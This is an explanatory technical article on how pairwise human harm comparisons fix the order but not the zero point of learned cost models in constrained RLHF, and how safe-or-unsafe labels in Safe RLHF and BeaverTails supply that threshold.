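# Pairwise safety comparisons and the missing absolute threshold for cost constraints

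## What does a safety constraint need, and what do human comparisons provide?

Constrained reinforcement learning trains an AI system to earn as much reward as it can while keeping a second score, its cost, below a limit. The reward measures how well the system does its task, and the cost measures the harm or risk involved. For many kinds of harm, nobody can write down a usable formula, so developers learn the cost from people. They show raters two behaviours, ask which is less harmful, and fit a scoring function to many such answers. These pairwise safety comparisons rank behaviours by harm but do not show where behaviour stops being acceptable, and a limit on cost makes little sense without that threshold.

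### Reward, cost and limit

The system being trained is a *policy*, a rule that assigns a probability to each possible action in each situation. For a simulated robot, the actions are movements, and one whole run of situations and actions is called a trajectory. For a language model, the situation is the user's prompt, and the actions are the possible responses. Ordinary reinforcement learning makes actions that lead to high reward more probable.

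An invented case shows why reward alone can be a bad guide. Someone asks a chatbot how to open a locked front door without the key. The chatbot could refuse. It could give a careful answer, explaining what a locksmith does and what proof of residence to have ready. Or it could give full instructions for defeating the lock without leaving a mark. Suppose the responses carry these scores:

| Response | Reward | Cost |
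|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 0 | −2 |
| Careful answer | 1 | −1 |
| Full harmful answer | 3 | 2 |

Higher cost is worse, and costs can be negative. Training on reward alone pushes the policy towards the burglar's instructions every time, since 3 beats 1 and 0. The constrained problem is different:

maximise E[R] subject to E[C] ≤ b

Here R is reward, C is cost, and E is the average over prompts and the policy's responses to them. The cost limit b, sometimes called the cost budget, is the highest average cost the policy may have. This set-up is called a constrained Markov decision process. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017) gives the general form, which allows any number of cost functions, each with its own limit, and adds up costs over a trajectory, with later steps counting for less. The best policy is the one with the highest reward among those that meet every limit. The framework originated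 outside AI safety. Eitan Altman's textbook, according to its publisher Routledge, concerns a single controller with several objectives, such as keeping delays short while keeping throughput high.

In engineering problems like that one, the designer can often write the cost function by hand, so its numbers have a meaning before training begins. If a robot incurs a cost of 1 for every collision, then b = 2 means an average of two collisions per run (ignoring the discount on later steps), and people can debate whether that is too many.

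Many training algorithms enforce the limit indirectly, through a weight λ called the Lagrange multiplier. They train the policy on a combined score, reward minus λ times cost. *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the usual procedure, which alternates between improving the policy under the current weight and adjusting the weight. While the average cost is above b, λ rises, which the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes as a stronger penalty for unsafe behaviour. Once the average cost drops below b, λ falls, though never below zero.

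The locked door example shows the effect of λ. At λ = 0, the harmful answer has the highest combined score, 3. At λ = 0.8, its score falls to 1.4, while the careful answer, whose cost is negative, rises to 1.8 and the refusal rises to 1.6, so the careful answer wins. At λ = 2, the refusal wins with 4. The designer doesn't have to guess which weight is right, because once the designer chooses b, the gap between the average cost and b adjusts λ.

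### From comparisons to a cost model

The method for learning a score from comparisons comes from reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) applied it to deep neural networks. People watched pairs of one- to two-second clips from Atari games and simulated robots and picked the better clip. A network learned a reward function from their choices, and the policy trained on that function. A simulated hopping robot learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour of human time. For language models, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes three steps. Developers train a model to follow instructions, then collect preferences and fit a *reward model* to them, and finally optimise the language model against the reward model's scores. Because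 those scores are only a proxy for what people want, developers usually add a penalty that keeps the policy close to the *reference policy*, which is the model as it was at the start of the last step.

The same process produces a *cost model* when raters are asked "which is more harmful?" instead of "which is more helpful?". In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) asked the two questions separately while training a 7-billion-parameter language model. Raters agreed 69.0% of the time on helpfulness and 66.5% on safety, compared with 61.7% when giving a single overall preference. Asking separately therefore seems to make the raters' job somewhat clearer, and it also produces the two scores that a constrained problem requires.

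The link between scores and comparisons is the Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It treats each verdict as partly random, with odds that depend on the gap between two scores:

P(raters judge A more harmful than B) = σ(C(A) − C(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. In the locked-door example, the careful answer has a cost of −1 and the refusal −2. The gap is 1, and σ(1) is about 0.73, so raters should call the careful answer the more harmful of the two about 73% of the time. The gap between the harmful answer and the careful one is 3, which gives a probability of about 95%. Equal costs give 50%. Christiano and colleagues compare the scheme to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' points predicts how often one beats the other.

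In training, the developer uses the formula to find the costs that make the raters' verdicts most probable. This means minimising the *ranking loss*, −log σ(C(A) − C(B)), over all pairs in which raters found A more harmful than B. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (Li, Ruan and Geng, 2026) applies the same formula to whole robot trajectories, where the cost of a trajectory is the discounted sum of the costs of its steps.

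### Why raters compare

A cost limit would be easier to set if raters scored every response, say from 1 to 10, but people use scales inconsistently. One rater may give a 7 where another gives an 8, some raters stay near the middle, and the same rater's scores drift from day to day. Kiritchenko and Mohammad (2017) measured this drift in *Best-Worst Scaling More Reliable than Rating Scales*. Their crowdworkers rated English words and phrases on a nine-point scale from extremely negative to extremely positive, and 180 of the terms appeared twice. Workers gave a different score in 37% of the repeats, and those scores differed by 1.27 points on average.

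Kiritchenko and Mohammad also had workers pick the most positive and most negative of four terms, which settles five of the six possible pairs. They split the annotations in half and measured how well the rankings from the two halves agreed. With plenty of annotations, comparisons had only a small advantage over ratings, with a correlation of 0.98 against 0.95. The advantage was very large on awkward items such as positive phrases containing a negation ("nothing wrong"), where the correlations were 0.79 and 0.17. *Ruddit* (2021) applied the same method to the offensiveness of Reddit comments, which is closer to harm.

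The cleanest test of comparisons against ratings concerns taste. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026) had the same experts both rate and compare the same Chinese paintings. Agreement, measured on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.795 for the comparisons and 0.697 for the ratings.

It is less clear whether ratings of harm are equally unreliable. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), experts who scored AI responses about mental health agreed very poorly on the severity of potential harm. The reliability was 0.186, which means that less than a fifth of the variation in scores came from real differences between the responses. *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (2026), however, found generally strong agreement on a five-point harm scale. Its raters almost never disagreed by a wide margin. They disagreed most often over whether a response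 was "not at all" or "mildly" harmful, which is a problem because the line between safe and unsafe would probably be drawn roughly there.

Christiano and colleagues chose comparisons because people found it much easier to give consistent comparisons than consistent scores. In tests with simulated feedback instead of human raters, training a network to predict comparisons also worked much better on the robot tasks than training it to predict scores, though neither approach was consistently better on Atari games. However, *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) points out that each comparison carries relatively little information.

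Some researchers think the field gave up on numerical judgments too early. For *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (2025), five labellers put willingness-to-pay values on more than 25,000 pairs of responses. This took them only 6–10% longer than plain comparisons, and training on the values cut the mean squared error by 56% relative to a Bradley-Terry model. This is decent evidence that people can express how strongly they prefer one response to another, but weaker evidence that they can place a single response on a fixed scale, since the labellers saw two responses at a time. *Peering Through Preferences* (2023) reports that scores given to responses side by side were inconsistent with scores given to the same responses one at a time in 58% of 500 comparisons, perhaps because raters attend to different qualities in the two settings.

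### Two numbers called "threshold"

The word "threshold" covers two different things in this literature, and confusing them causes trouble later on.

The *zero point* is the cost value, 0 by convention, that should separate safe responses from unsafe ones. It applies to a single response. In the locked-door table, the refusal and the careful answer have costs below zero, and the harmful answer has a cost above zero.

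The *cost limit* b applies only to a policy's average cost. A policy that gives the careful answer three times in four and the harmful answer the fourth time has an average cost of −0.25. It meets a limit of b = 0 even though a quarter of its responses have positive cost, but it would fail a limit of b = −1.

Dai and colleagues started from the strict requirement that every response to every prompt have a cost of at most 0. Reinforcement learning cannot easily guarantee that, so they constrained the average cost instead and added an adjustable constant, d, to control the probability of harmful responses. The resulting limits on the average cost were 0, −3 and −3 in their three rounds of training.

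Notation varies enough to trip up a careful reader:

| Source | Constraint as written | Value of b |
|---|---|---|
| *Constrained Policy Optimization* | J_C ≤ d, where J_C is the expected cost | d |
| Dai and colleagues | E[C] + d ≤ 0 | −d |
| Li and colleagues, true cost | E[C] ≤ d | d |
| Li and colleagues, learned cost | E[Ĉ] ≤ 0 | 0 |

A larger d loosens the constraint in *Constrained Policy Optimization* and tightens it in *Safe RLHF*. Li and colleagues set the limit on their learned cost Ĉ to 0 and want Ĉ to be 0 for a trajectory whose true cost is d, so the zero point in their method is also the cost limit.

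Even where the two differ, the meaning of the cost limit depends on the zero point. A limit of b = 0 means "on average, no worse than a borderline response" only if a cost of 0 corresponds to a borderline response. If it corresponds to something worse, the same limit permits more harm, and nothing in the training run will reveal the error.

Comparisons give no direct evidence about where that borderline lies. The Bradley-Terry formula uses only the difference C(A) − C(B), so, as Lambert notes, adding the same constant to every score does not change the predicted probabilities. Raters' verdicts are also relative. When raters compare two sets of burglary instructions, they still judge one less harmful, even though both are harmful.

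For a reward model, the lack of an absolute level hardly matters. The textbook *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) presents it as an advantage, because raters need not give consistent absolute ratings when only differences count. Christiano and colleagues noted that their data did not determine the absolute level of the learned rewards, and shifted the rewards to an average of zero. A policy trained to maximise reward needs to learn which behaviour scores higher, and comparisons are enough for that.

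The safety constraint E[C] ≤ b compares an average cost with a fixed limit, but raters who only make comparisons don't provide numerical values. Li and colleagues point out that the Bradley-Terry model learns relative order, while a constraint on expected cost requires absolute values. Zhao and colleagues had a similar problem in their work on paintings. Comparisons gave them a reliable order in arbitrary units, and they had to use paintings on whose ratings the experts largely agreed to tie that order to a 1–5 scale.

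## Why can comparisons alone not say where safe ends?

Suppose a cost model C fits the raters' verdicts under the Bradley-Terry formula, which uses only the differences between costs. Pick any number c and define a second cost model C′ by adding c to every cost. For any two responses A and B,

C′(A) − C′(B) = (C(A) + c) − (C(B) + c) = C(A) − C(B)

The constant cancels, so C and C′ give every possible comparison the same probability and have the same ranking loss. This property is called shift invariance. Collecting more comparisons therefore can't distinguish C from C′.

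Statisticians usually set the zero point by convention. *Alternative Strategies for Active Learning with Bayesian Bradley Terry Model* (2026) notes that the scores have no unique values without a constraint on their location, so it makes them sum to zero. This works well for ranking, but in a safety constraint it would make a "borderline" response one of average harm for the data set. In a data set containing only burglary manuals, the milder manuals would have negative costs and so count as safe.

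### One set of comparisons, five cost models

In the locked-door example, the refusal, the careful answer and the full harmful answer have costs of −2, −1 and 2, and rewards of 0, 1 and 3. Adding a constant to all three costs gives other cost models that fit the same comparisons equally well. With the limit fixed at E[C] ≤ 0, they lead to very different results:

| Constant added | Costs (refusal, careful, harmful) | Highest-reward policy with E[C] ≤ 0 |
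|---|---|---|
| −5 | −7, −6, −3 | Always the harmful answer |
| 0 | −2, −1, 2 | Careful answer 2/3 of the time, harmful answer 1/3 |
| +1 | −1, 0, 3 | Always the careful answer |
| +2 | 0, 1, 4 | Always refuse |
| +3 | 1, 2, 5 | No policy meets the limit |

The second row produces a mixture because the constraint applies to the average cost. If the policy gives the harmful answer with probability p and the careful answer otherwise, its average cost is −1 + 3p, which reaches 0 at p = 1/3. In the first row, even the burglar's instructions have a negative cost, so the constraint rules out nothing. In the last row, even a refusal has a cost above the limit, so the Lagrange multiplier λ keeps rising and the policy ends up refusing every time while still violating the constraint.

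The constraint E[C + c] ≤ b is the same as E[C] ≤ b − c, so a zero point that is off by c changes the effective cost limit by c, even though the stated limit is still b.

The most common test of a learned score, its accuracy on comparisons held back from training, would not catch the error. All five cost models in the table make the same predictions, so they have the same accuracy. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026), a monograph on the theory of deep learning, recommends judging reward models by this accuracy along with their calibration and the behaviour they lead to.

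### A different constant for every prompt

For language models, the ambiguity goes further. Raters normally compare two responses to the same prompt, so the constant only has to be the same within a prompt. Zhao proves this for rewards, and the proof for costs is identical. Write C(x, y) for the cost of response y to prompt x, and add a constant c(x) that may vary from prompt to prompt. Then

[C(x, A) + c(x)] − [C(x, B) + c(x)] = C(x, A) − C(x, B)

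and again no comparison changes. In Zhao's words, the zero level of such a model is "arbitrary for each prompt".

A constraint on the average cost hides some of this. Suppose half of all users ask about the locked door and half ask for a pancake recipe, which has a cost of −3 with an allergy warning and −2 without one. If we subtract 4 from every cost on the door prompt and add 4 to every cost on the recipe prompt, the changes cancel in the average, because the policy doesn't influence which prompts arrive. Constrained training would therefore produce the same policy as before. But the burglary instructions would now have a cost of −2, and the two recipes would have costs of 1 and 2. A filter that blocked individual responses with positive costs would block both recipes and allow the burglary instructions.

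In practice, one network scores all the prompts, so the scores of similar prompts tend to move together because of the network's design, not because of anything the raters said. *ResponseRank* (2025), which proposes a way to learn the strength of preferences, points out that learned scores are meaningful only between items that the training comparisons connect. If raters also compared the harm of responses to different prompts, and those comparisons connected the prompts sufficiently, all the c(x) would have to be equal. Their shared value would still be undetermined, which is enough to produce every row of the table.

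### Why reward maximisation is unaffected

The same ambiguity exists in reward models, where it does little damage. In the last step of RLHF, a developer maximises the average reward minus a penalty, with strength β, for drifting from the reference policy. Zhao gives the standard derivation of the best policy:

π(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(R(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

π_ref is the reference policy, and Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities for prompt x add up to 1. Adding c(x) to every reward multiplies the numerator by exp(c(x)/β). It multiplies Z(x) by the same factor, so the policy stays the same. For the locked door, with β = 1 and a reference policy that gives each of the three answers equally often, the rewards 0, 1 and 3 lead to probabilities of about 4%, 11% and 84%. Rewards of 10, 11 and 13 lead to exactly the same probabilities.

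Training algorithms can't compute this formula over all possible responses, so they improve the policy in small steps, following the gradient of the average reward. The constant disappears there as well. The gradient is the average of R · ∇log π, and adding c to R adds

c · E[∇log π] = c · ∇Σπ = c · ∇1 = 0

In words, the probabilities always add up to 1, so no adjustment can make every response more likely at once, and a bonus that every response receives gives the policy no direction to move in. (The constant can make estimates from a finite sample noisier.)

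The argument also covers half of constrained training. For a fixed λ, the policy trains on R − λC, and a constant added to C changes this score by the same amount for every response, which has no effect. The damage comes from the other half of the procedure, the adjustment of λ:

λ ← max(0, λ + η(E[C] − b))

where η is a step size. Here the average cost appears on its own, with no second cost to subtract, and any error in the zero point goes straight into λ. If the costs are all too low, λ falls to zero and the policy trains on reward alone. A developer who set λ by hand would avoid the problem, at the price of never saying how much harm is too much.

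Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, give a general test for when this kind of ambiguity matters. Let f(R) be the data that a true reward function R would generate, given unlimited data, and let g(R) be whatever the developer wants to compute from it. The data are guaranteed to suffice if

f(R₁) = f(R₂) implies g(R₁) = g(R₂)

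for every pair of reward functions. When g is the best response to a prompt, adding a constant to the reward leaves both f and g alone, and the shift is harmless. Skalse and colleagues study rewards, but the test carries over to costs. Let g be the set of policies that satisfy E[C] ≤ 0. The costs (−2, −1, 2) and (1, 2, 5) generate the same comparisons, but the first allows many policies and the second allows none, so comparisons fail the test.

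### Trajectories of different lengths

A robot's cost usually builds up step by step, so if a developer adds a constant k to the cost of every step, the total cost of a trajectory rises by k times its length. (With discounting it rises by less, but the increase still depends only on the length.) If k is 0.1, the costs of two 100-step trajectories both rise by 10, and the comparison between them stays the same. The cost of a 60-step trajectory rises by only 6, so its gap to a 100-step trajectory changes by 4. If raters had been split evenly between these two trajectories, the altered model would predict that about 98% of them call the longer one more harmful. Therefore, only comparisons between trajectories of different lengths carry some evidence about k.

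Most experiments use clips of equal length, and with these clips even ordinary reward maximisation can go wrong. In *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) describe a simple grid in which the policy loses 1 point for every step until it reaches a goal. Adding 2 points to every step means each step earns 1, so the best policy avoids the goal for as long as it can. Comparisons of equal-length clips fit both versions equally well.

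In an example from *Parenting* (2019), a simulated agent has to reach a goal, and a box stands in its way. The short route pushes the box permanently into a corner, and the long route avoids this. A reward function that gives +1 for the goal and −1 for the irreversible push scores the long route at 1 and the short route at 0. If the function also subtracts 1 per step, the long route scores −6 and the short route −5, so the policy trained on this second function makes the irreversible push. *Parenting* adds that a developer could tune the constant by trial and error, but would have to do so again for each new task, and the trials could themselves be unsafe.

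Christiano and colleagues avoided the issue by removing all variable-length episodes. They gave a different reason, namely that the moment an episode ends (when the robot falls over, say) reveals something about the task that should have come from human feedback alone. Knox and colleagues suspect that the shift problem partly explains why fixed-length episodes are so common in this research.

Knox and colleagues also tried a repair, which set the reward to exactly 0 for the time after an episode has ended and included clips that end early in the comparisons. This gives the reward scale a fixed zero point, and without it the standard method did very badly on their grid tasks with variable lengths. They call the repair imperfect because it assumes that people value the time after the end at zero. That assumption could easily fail for costs, since a robot that has fallen over in a hospital corridor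 is still in the way after the episode ends. The zero point also only marks where there is no further harm, so somebody would still have to decide how much harm above it is acceptable.

All of this assumes that people judge a clip by adding up what happens in it. Knox and colleagues argue that people come closer to judging *regret*, which is how far the behaviour fell short of the best available behaviour. On 1,812 human comparisons, regret predicted the verdicts better than sums did, with an average loss of 0.573 against 0.620 (guessing gives 0.693). They also prove that unlimited comparisons based on regret would determine which policies are best, even when clip lengths vary. This is an advance for learning rewards, but it doesn't supply a safety threshold. Zero regret means the behaviour was the best possible, which is a much stricter standard than being acceptable. For a single response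 to a prompt, regret is the highest available reward minus the response's reward, so the constant c(x) cancels again.

### What comparisons do fix

Comparisons fix more than the order of the costs. Turning the Bradley-Terry formula around gives the gap between two costs from the share P of raters who call A more harmful:

C(A) − C(B) = log(P / (1 − P))

If 90% of raters call A worse than B, the gap is 2.2. If 55% do, it is 0.2.

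The psychologist Louis Thurstone used the same idea, with a bell curve in place of the logistic function, to measure how serious people think crimes are. For *The Method of Paired Comparisons for Social Values* (1927), he gave 266 University of Chicago students all 171 pairs of 19 offences and asked which offence in each pair was worse. The resulting scale reproduced their answers quite well. For example, it predicted that 83% would call seduction worse than forgery, and 82% did, although a few other predictions were off by 8 or 9 points. Thurstone set the scale's zero at vagrancy, which the students judged least serious, so that all the values would be positive, but he called this origin arbitrary. Putting the zero at homicide would have made nearly every value negative and fitted the answers equally well. A legislator could not use either zero to decide which of the 19 acts to punish.

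He measured in units of the random variation in the students' judgments, and learned costs have a similar unit. If a second group of raters held the same views but judged with half as much noise, the gaps between the fitted costs would double. A limit of E[C] ≤ 0 would still be correct if the zero point was right, but a limit of E[C] ≤ −1 would now be equivalent to E[C] ≤ −0.5 on the old scale.

Raters who never disagree are even worse for this purpose, since we can learn only the order from their verdicts. Knox and colleagues show that the order may not be enough even to choose the best action. In their example, a safe action earns 0, and a risky one has equal chances of winning a prize or losing 10. The risky action is worth taking if the prize is 11 but not if it is 9, yet raters without noise give the same ranking in both cases, preferring winning to safety and safety to losing.

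Averages over a policy's behaviour depend on the gaps in the same way. Li and colleagues point out that two cost distributions can rank trajectories identically and still have different means, so that only one satisfies a constraint. The problem is most serious for rare and very harmful behaviour. Suppose the careful answer to the locked-door question costs −1, and the harmful answer costs 8 according to one model and 11 according to another. A policy that gives the harmful answer one time in ten has an average cost of −0.1 under the first model and 0.2 under the second, so it satisfies the constraint only under the first. To tell the models apart by direct comparison, a developer would have to detect whether one rater in about 8,000 or one in about 163,000 calls the careful answer more harmful. Responses of intermediate harm can help, because several moderate gaps add up to a large one,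 but the data set has to contain them.

### The scale-origin problem in psychology

Psychologists have long known about the missing zero, which Ulf Böckenholt's *Comparative judgments as an alternative to ratings* (2004) calls the problem of the scale origin. People may judge one item more positively than another, but this doesn't show whether either item is attractive. Böckenholt thinks all comparative methods share this limitation and offers three methods that may locate the origin.

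Thurstone tried to find a natural zero. *The Measurement of Value*, a paper he presented in 1952, describes an experiment then in progress on birthday presents. Several hundred people chose between single presents, which gave each present a value on a scale with an arbitrary origin. They were also asked questions such as whether they would rather have presents A and B together or present C alone.

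An invented example shows why the extra questions help. Say that A, B and C have values of 5, 6 and 8 on the arbitrary scale, and that people are indifferent between A and B together and C alone. If every value on this scale is too high by c, and if the true values of presents simply add up, then

(5 − c) + (6 − c) = 8 − c

which gives c = 3. The true values are 2, 3 and 5. In his introduction to a later collection of papers, Thurstone reports that his laboratory in Chapel Hill had determined the zero point by experiment and had shown that the values were additive.

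The trick works because it compares two items with one, so the constant no longer cancels. It would be hard to repeat with harmful responses because harms don't simply add up. For example, a second set of instructions for opening the same lock adds very little to the harm of the first. Thurstone's zero is also a present worth nothing to its recipient. The corresponding zero for harm would be a response that does no harm, but a safety constraint needs the point at which harm becomes unacceptable. People have to decide where that point is, and they could agree on which responses are harmless while disagreeing about how much harm to allow.

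Rho and Lee (2025), in *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling*, describe how this limitation affects today's reward models. A common way to improve a language model's output is to generate N responses and show the user the one with the highest score. Because the score comes from comparisons, it identifies the best of the N but doesn't indicate whether that response is good enough. On a hard prompt, the user may get the least bad of many poor responses. In their experiments, the number of times this procedure let an unacceptable response through more than doubled as N rose from 1 to 32. Their remedy is to also let raters reject all the responses they are shown.

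## How does a safe-or-unsafe label fix the zero point?

Comparisons don't fix the zero point because adding the same constant to both costs leaves their difference unchanged. A safe-or-unsafe label applies to a single response, so it constrains the sign of that response's cost. If raters label the burglary instructions unsafe but the cost model gives them a negative cost, the model is wrong and training can correct it. *Safe RLHF*, by Dai and colleagues, uses this idea to train one cost model on both comparisons and safety labels.

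The labelling scheme and an early version of the training loss come from largely the same group at Peking University. In *BeaverTails*, Ji, Liu and colleagues (2023) released safety labels for about 334,000 prompt-response pairs, along with about 362,000 comparisons.

### Label first, rank second

Raters in both projects worked in two stages. They first checked one response to a prompt against 14 categories of harm, including violence, privacy violation, self-harm and controversial political topics. They labeled the response "safe" only if it posed no risk in any category. They then ranked several responses to the same prompt twice, once for harmlessness and once for helpfulness. In *Safe RLHF*, each prompt had three to six responses, so one ranking gave between 3 and 15 pairwise comparisons.

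The label covers the prompt and the response together. A pair with a harmful question can still be labeled safe if the answer removes the risk, while a pair in which the response to an antisemitic remark is "I agree!" is labeled unsafe.

Ji and colleagues first had raters judge safety and rank the responses in a single step, and rejected every batch they inspected in the first two weeks. Much of the disagreement was about what a harmless answer to a harmful question looks like. Splitting the task in two raised agreement by about 15%, and over two months the agreement between raters and researchers rose from 60–70% to 88–92%. The project had also hired only the 70 or so candidates, out of roughly 200, who matched the researchers' answers on at least 90% of a test. The raters therefore learned to apply a line between safe and unsafe that was largely the researchers' own.

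Under the written instructions, a sweeping insult about a politician's supporters is unsafe. A false account of what happened on January 6 is labeled safe because the error is judged to have no bearing on safety, law or morality, but telling a user that 4,000 mg of salt is fine to eat is labeled unsafe. Different instructions would produce different labels, and therefore a different zero point.

Raters also saw the safety labels while they ranked, and they had to place every unsafe response below every safe one. Among safe responses, the instructions rank an answer with advice, facts or legal guidance above a plain refusal. Under these rules, the careful answer about the locked door might well have a lower cost than the refusal, which would reverse their order in the invented costs used so far.

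### The loss for one pair

Write C_w for the cost of the more harmful response in a pair and C_l for the cost of the less harmful one. Let s be +1 for a response with an unsafe label and −1 for a response with a safe label. Dai and colleagues minimise the average of

L = −log σ(C_w − C_l) − log σ(s_w · C_w) − log σ(s_l · C_l)

The first term is the ranking loss from the Bradley-Terry model. The other two terms, one for each response, make up the sign loss. A sign term is small when the cost and the label have the same sign, and it grows steadily as the cost moves further onto the wrong side of zero. The *BeaverTails* loss combines the same two losses but averages the sign term over single responses instead of adding two terms per pair. As written, this gives the labels half as much weight.

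In the locked-door example, take the harmful answer (cost 2, unsafe) and the careful answer (cost −1, safe). The ranking loss is −log σ(3), or 0.049. The sign loss is −log σ(2) = 0.127 for the harmful answer and −log σ(1) = 0.313 for the careful one, since −1 times −1 is 1. The total is 0.489. Adding a constant to both costs changes the total:

| Constant added | Costs (careful, harmful) | Ranking loss | Sign loss, careful | Sign loss, harmful | Total |
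|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | −6, −3 | 0.049 | 0.002 | 3.049 | 3.100 |
| −0.5 | −1.5, 1.5 | 0.049 | 0.201 | 0.201 | 0.451 |
| 0 | −1, 2 | 0.049 | 0.313 | 0.127 | 0.489 |
| +2 | 1, 4 | 0.049 | 1.313 | 0.018 | 1.380 |

The ranking loss is the same in every row because it is shift-invariant, while the sign loss differs between rows. For this pair alone, the best constant is −0.5, which puts zero halfway between the two responses.

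A pair with two unsafe responses can't fix the zero point by itself, because its loss keeps falling as the constant added to both costs rises. Its labels indicate only that both costs should be above zero, so safe labels elsewhere have to limit the rise. Pairs with two safe responses have the same problem in the opposite direction. Most pairs have two responses with the same label. In the first round of *Safe RLHF*, 12,811 pairs had two safe responses, 13,687 had two unsafe ones, and only 4,837, about 15%, had one of each. For many prompts, the position of zero therefore depends on what the network has learned from similar prompts.

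When both responses are safe, the ranking term pushes the cost of the less safe one up, while the sign term pushes it down. This conflict is related to what *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) calls a fundamental flaw in this kind of cost model.

Dai and colleagues also add a small penalty on the square of each cost to stabilise training, with a weight of 0 in the first round and 0.01 in the next two. This penalty depends on the absolute level of the costs too. Without any labels, it would set the average cost in the data to zero, the same arbitrary convention statisticians use.

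### A label as a comparison with an imagined response

The sign loss may look like a classifier bolted onto a ranking model, but it follows from the Bradley-Terry formula with one extra assumption. Suppose that for every prompt there is a "virtual response", y₀, that lies exactly on the border between safe and unsafe, and give it a cost of 0. A rater who labels a response y unsafe is in effect judging it more harmful than y₀. The formula gives this verdict the probability

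P(y more harmful than y₀) = σ(C(y) − C(y₀)) = σ(C(y))

A rater who labels y safe is judging y₀ the more harmful of the two, which has the probability

P(y₀ more harmful than y) = σ(C(y₀) − C(y)) = σ(−C(y))

Both results equal σ(s · C(y)), whose negative logarithm is the sign loss. One pair of responses therefore supplies three comparisons, one between the two responses and one between each response and the border. Nobody has to write the virtual response, because the loss uses only its cost.

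The safe-or-unsafe labels place the border between safe and unsafe responses on the cost scale, but using the number 0 for that border is still a convention. A developer could give y₀ a cost of 7 instead of 0, and every other cost would rise by 7, as would the right cost limit.

The virtual response also removes the separate constant for each prompt. The shift in the earlier example subtracted 4 from every cost on the locked-door prompt and added 4 to every cost on the pancake prompt. Safety labels make this shift easy to detect. With the instructions labeled unsafe and the recipes labeled safe, it raises the sign loss over these three responses from 0.30 to 5.57. Each prompt has its own virtual response, but all virtual responses have the same cost, so they put the prompts on a common scale without anyone having to compare responses to different prompts.

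### What a cost of 0 or −3 means

Under this model, σ(C) is the chance that a rater labels the response unsafe:

| Cost | Modelled chance of an unsafe label |
|---|---|
| −3 | 5% |
| −2 | 12% |
| −1 | 27% |
| 0 | 50% |
| 2 | 88% |

At the zero point, raters would split evenly on whether a response is safe. That is a fairly generous place to draw a safety line, since nearly half of raters could object to a response that falls just on the safe side. A developer who wants at most one rater in ten to object needs a cost below about −2.2. The cost limit of −3 that Dai and colleagues used in their later rounds corresponds to 5% of raters objecting only if every response has exactly that cost.

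The probability also mixes two kinds of uncertainty. A cost near 0 may mean that raters disagree about a response, or that they would all agree but the cost model can't predict which label they would choose. In the smaller *BeaverTails* release, only one rater labelled each response, so the data can't directly separate the two.

### One scale for two kinds of verdict

The derivation assumes that labels and comparisons measure the same quantity with the same amount of noise. To see what this involves, give each kind of verdict its own consistency:

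P(A judged more harmful than B) = σ(k · (C(A) − C(B)))

P(A labelled unsafe) = σ(m · C(A))

*Safe RLHF* sets both k and m to 1, which gives a response with a cost of −3 a 5% chance of being labeled unsafe. If k stays at 1 but raters are twice as consistent when they label as when they compare, m is 2 and the chance falls to 0.2%. If they are half as consistent, it rises to 18%. A cost of 0 gives 50% in all three cases, so the zero point is less sensitive to this assumption than a limit such as −3. In training, however, one set of costs has to fit both the comparisons and the labels, so the result is a compromise.

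There are good reasons to doubt the assumption. Annotators label a response unsafe if it falls into even one risky category on a checklist, but they rank responses by overall harm. Ji and colleagues found that the two can differ, since a response flagged in several categories is not necessarily more harmful than a response flagged in one.

Agreement between raters also differs. In the larger *BeaverTails* release, it was 81.68% for safety labels and only 60.91% for harmlessness rankings. If we treat all verdicts of each kind as equally hard, these figures imply that a typical response lies about 2.2 from the border on the cost scale, and that two responses to the same prompt are about 1.0 apart. This is quite plausible, because a single model wrote the responses and many of them probably resembled each other, so the gap in agreement does not refute the assumption. But less noise in the labels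 would explain the gap just as well. The larger release has 3.34 annotations per response on average, so researchers could check how often responses with a given cost receive unsafe labels.

The ranking rule violates the Bradley-Terry assumption in some cases. If an unsafe response has a cost of 0.1 and a safe one has a cost of −0.1, the Bradley-Terry formula gives a 55% chance that raters rank the unsafe one as more harmful. But raters who follow the instructions always rank it as more harmful, because the rule places any unsafe response above any safe one in harmfulness.

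### How accurate the cost models were

Dai and colleagues trained a new cost model in each of three rounds, and then a "unified" one on evenly balanced data from all three. They also trained a model on the first round's comparisons without the labels:

| Cost model | Accuracy on comparisons | Accuracy on safety labels |
|---|---|---|
| Round 1 | 74.47% | 95.62% |
| Round 2 | 76.07% | 84.54% |
| Round 3 | 74.17% | 85.88% |
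| Unified | 70.44% | 85.83% |
| Round 1, comparisons only | 69.5% | 55.4% |

The 74–76% accuracy on comparisons may be close to the best achievable, because raters agreed with each other on harmlessness only 66.5% of the time. If all pairs were equally hard, even a perfect model of the majority view would match a single rater about 79% of the time.

The figures for safety labels need more care, because the data changed between rounds. From the second round on, researchers added prompts designed to trick the current model into unsafe answers, and the model itself was becoming safer. Counting both responses in every pair, about 49% carried a safe label in the first round, 70% in the second and 89% in the third. In the first round, 95.62% is therefore far better than guessing. In the third, if the test data had the same mix, a rule that called everything safe would have scored 89% and beaten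 the cost model. Such a rule would catch no unsafe responses at all, which shows how little a single accuracy figure reveals when most responses are safe. (*BeaverTails* also reports 95.62% for its cost model, almost certainly from the same data, so it isn't independent confirmation.)

The model trained only on comparisons is the best direct evidence for the previous section's argument. It predicted comparisons reasonably well but safety labels barely better than chance. The costs of safe and unsafe responses overlapped so much that Dai and colleagues could find no workable threshold anywhere on the scale. If a single unknown constant had been the only problem, the two groups would have been shifted but still separate. Different constants for different prompts would produce this kind of overlap, though noisy comparisons could also have contributed.

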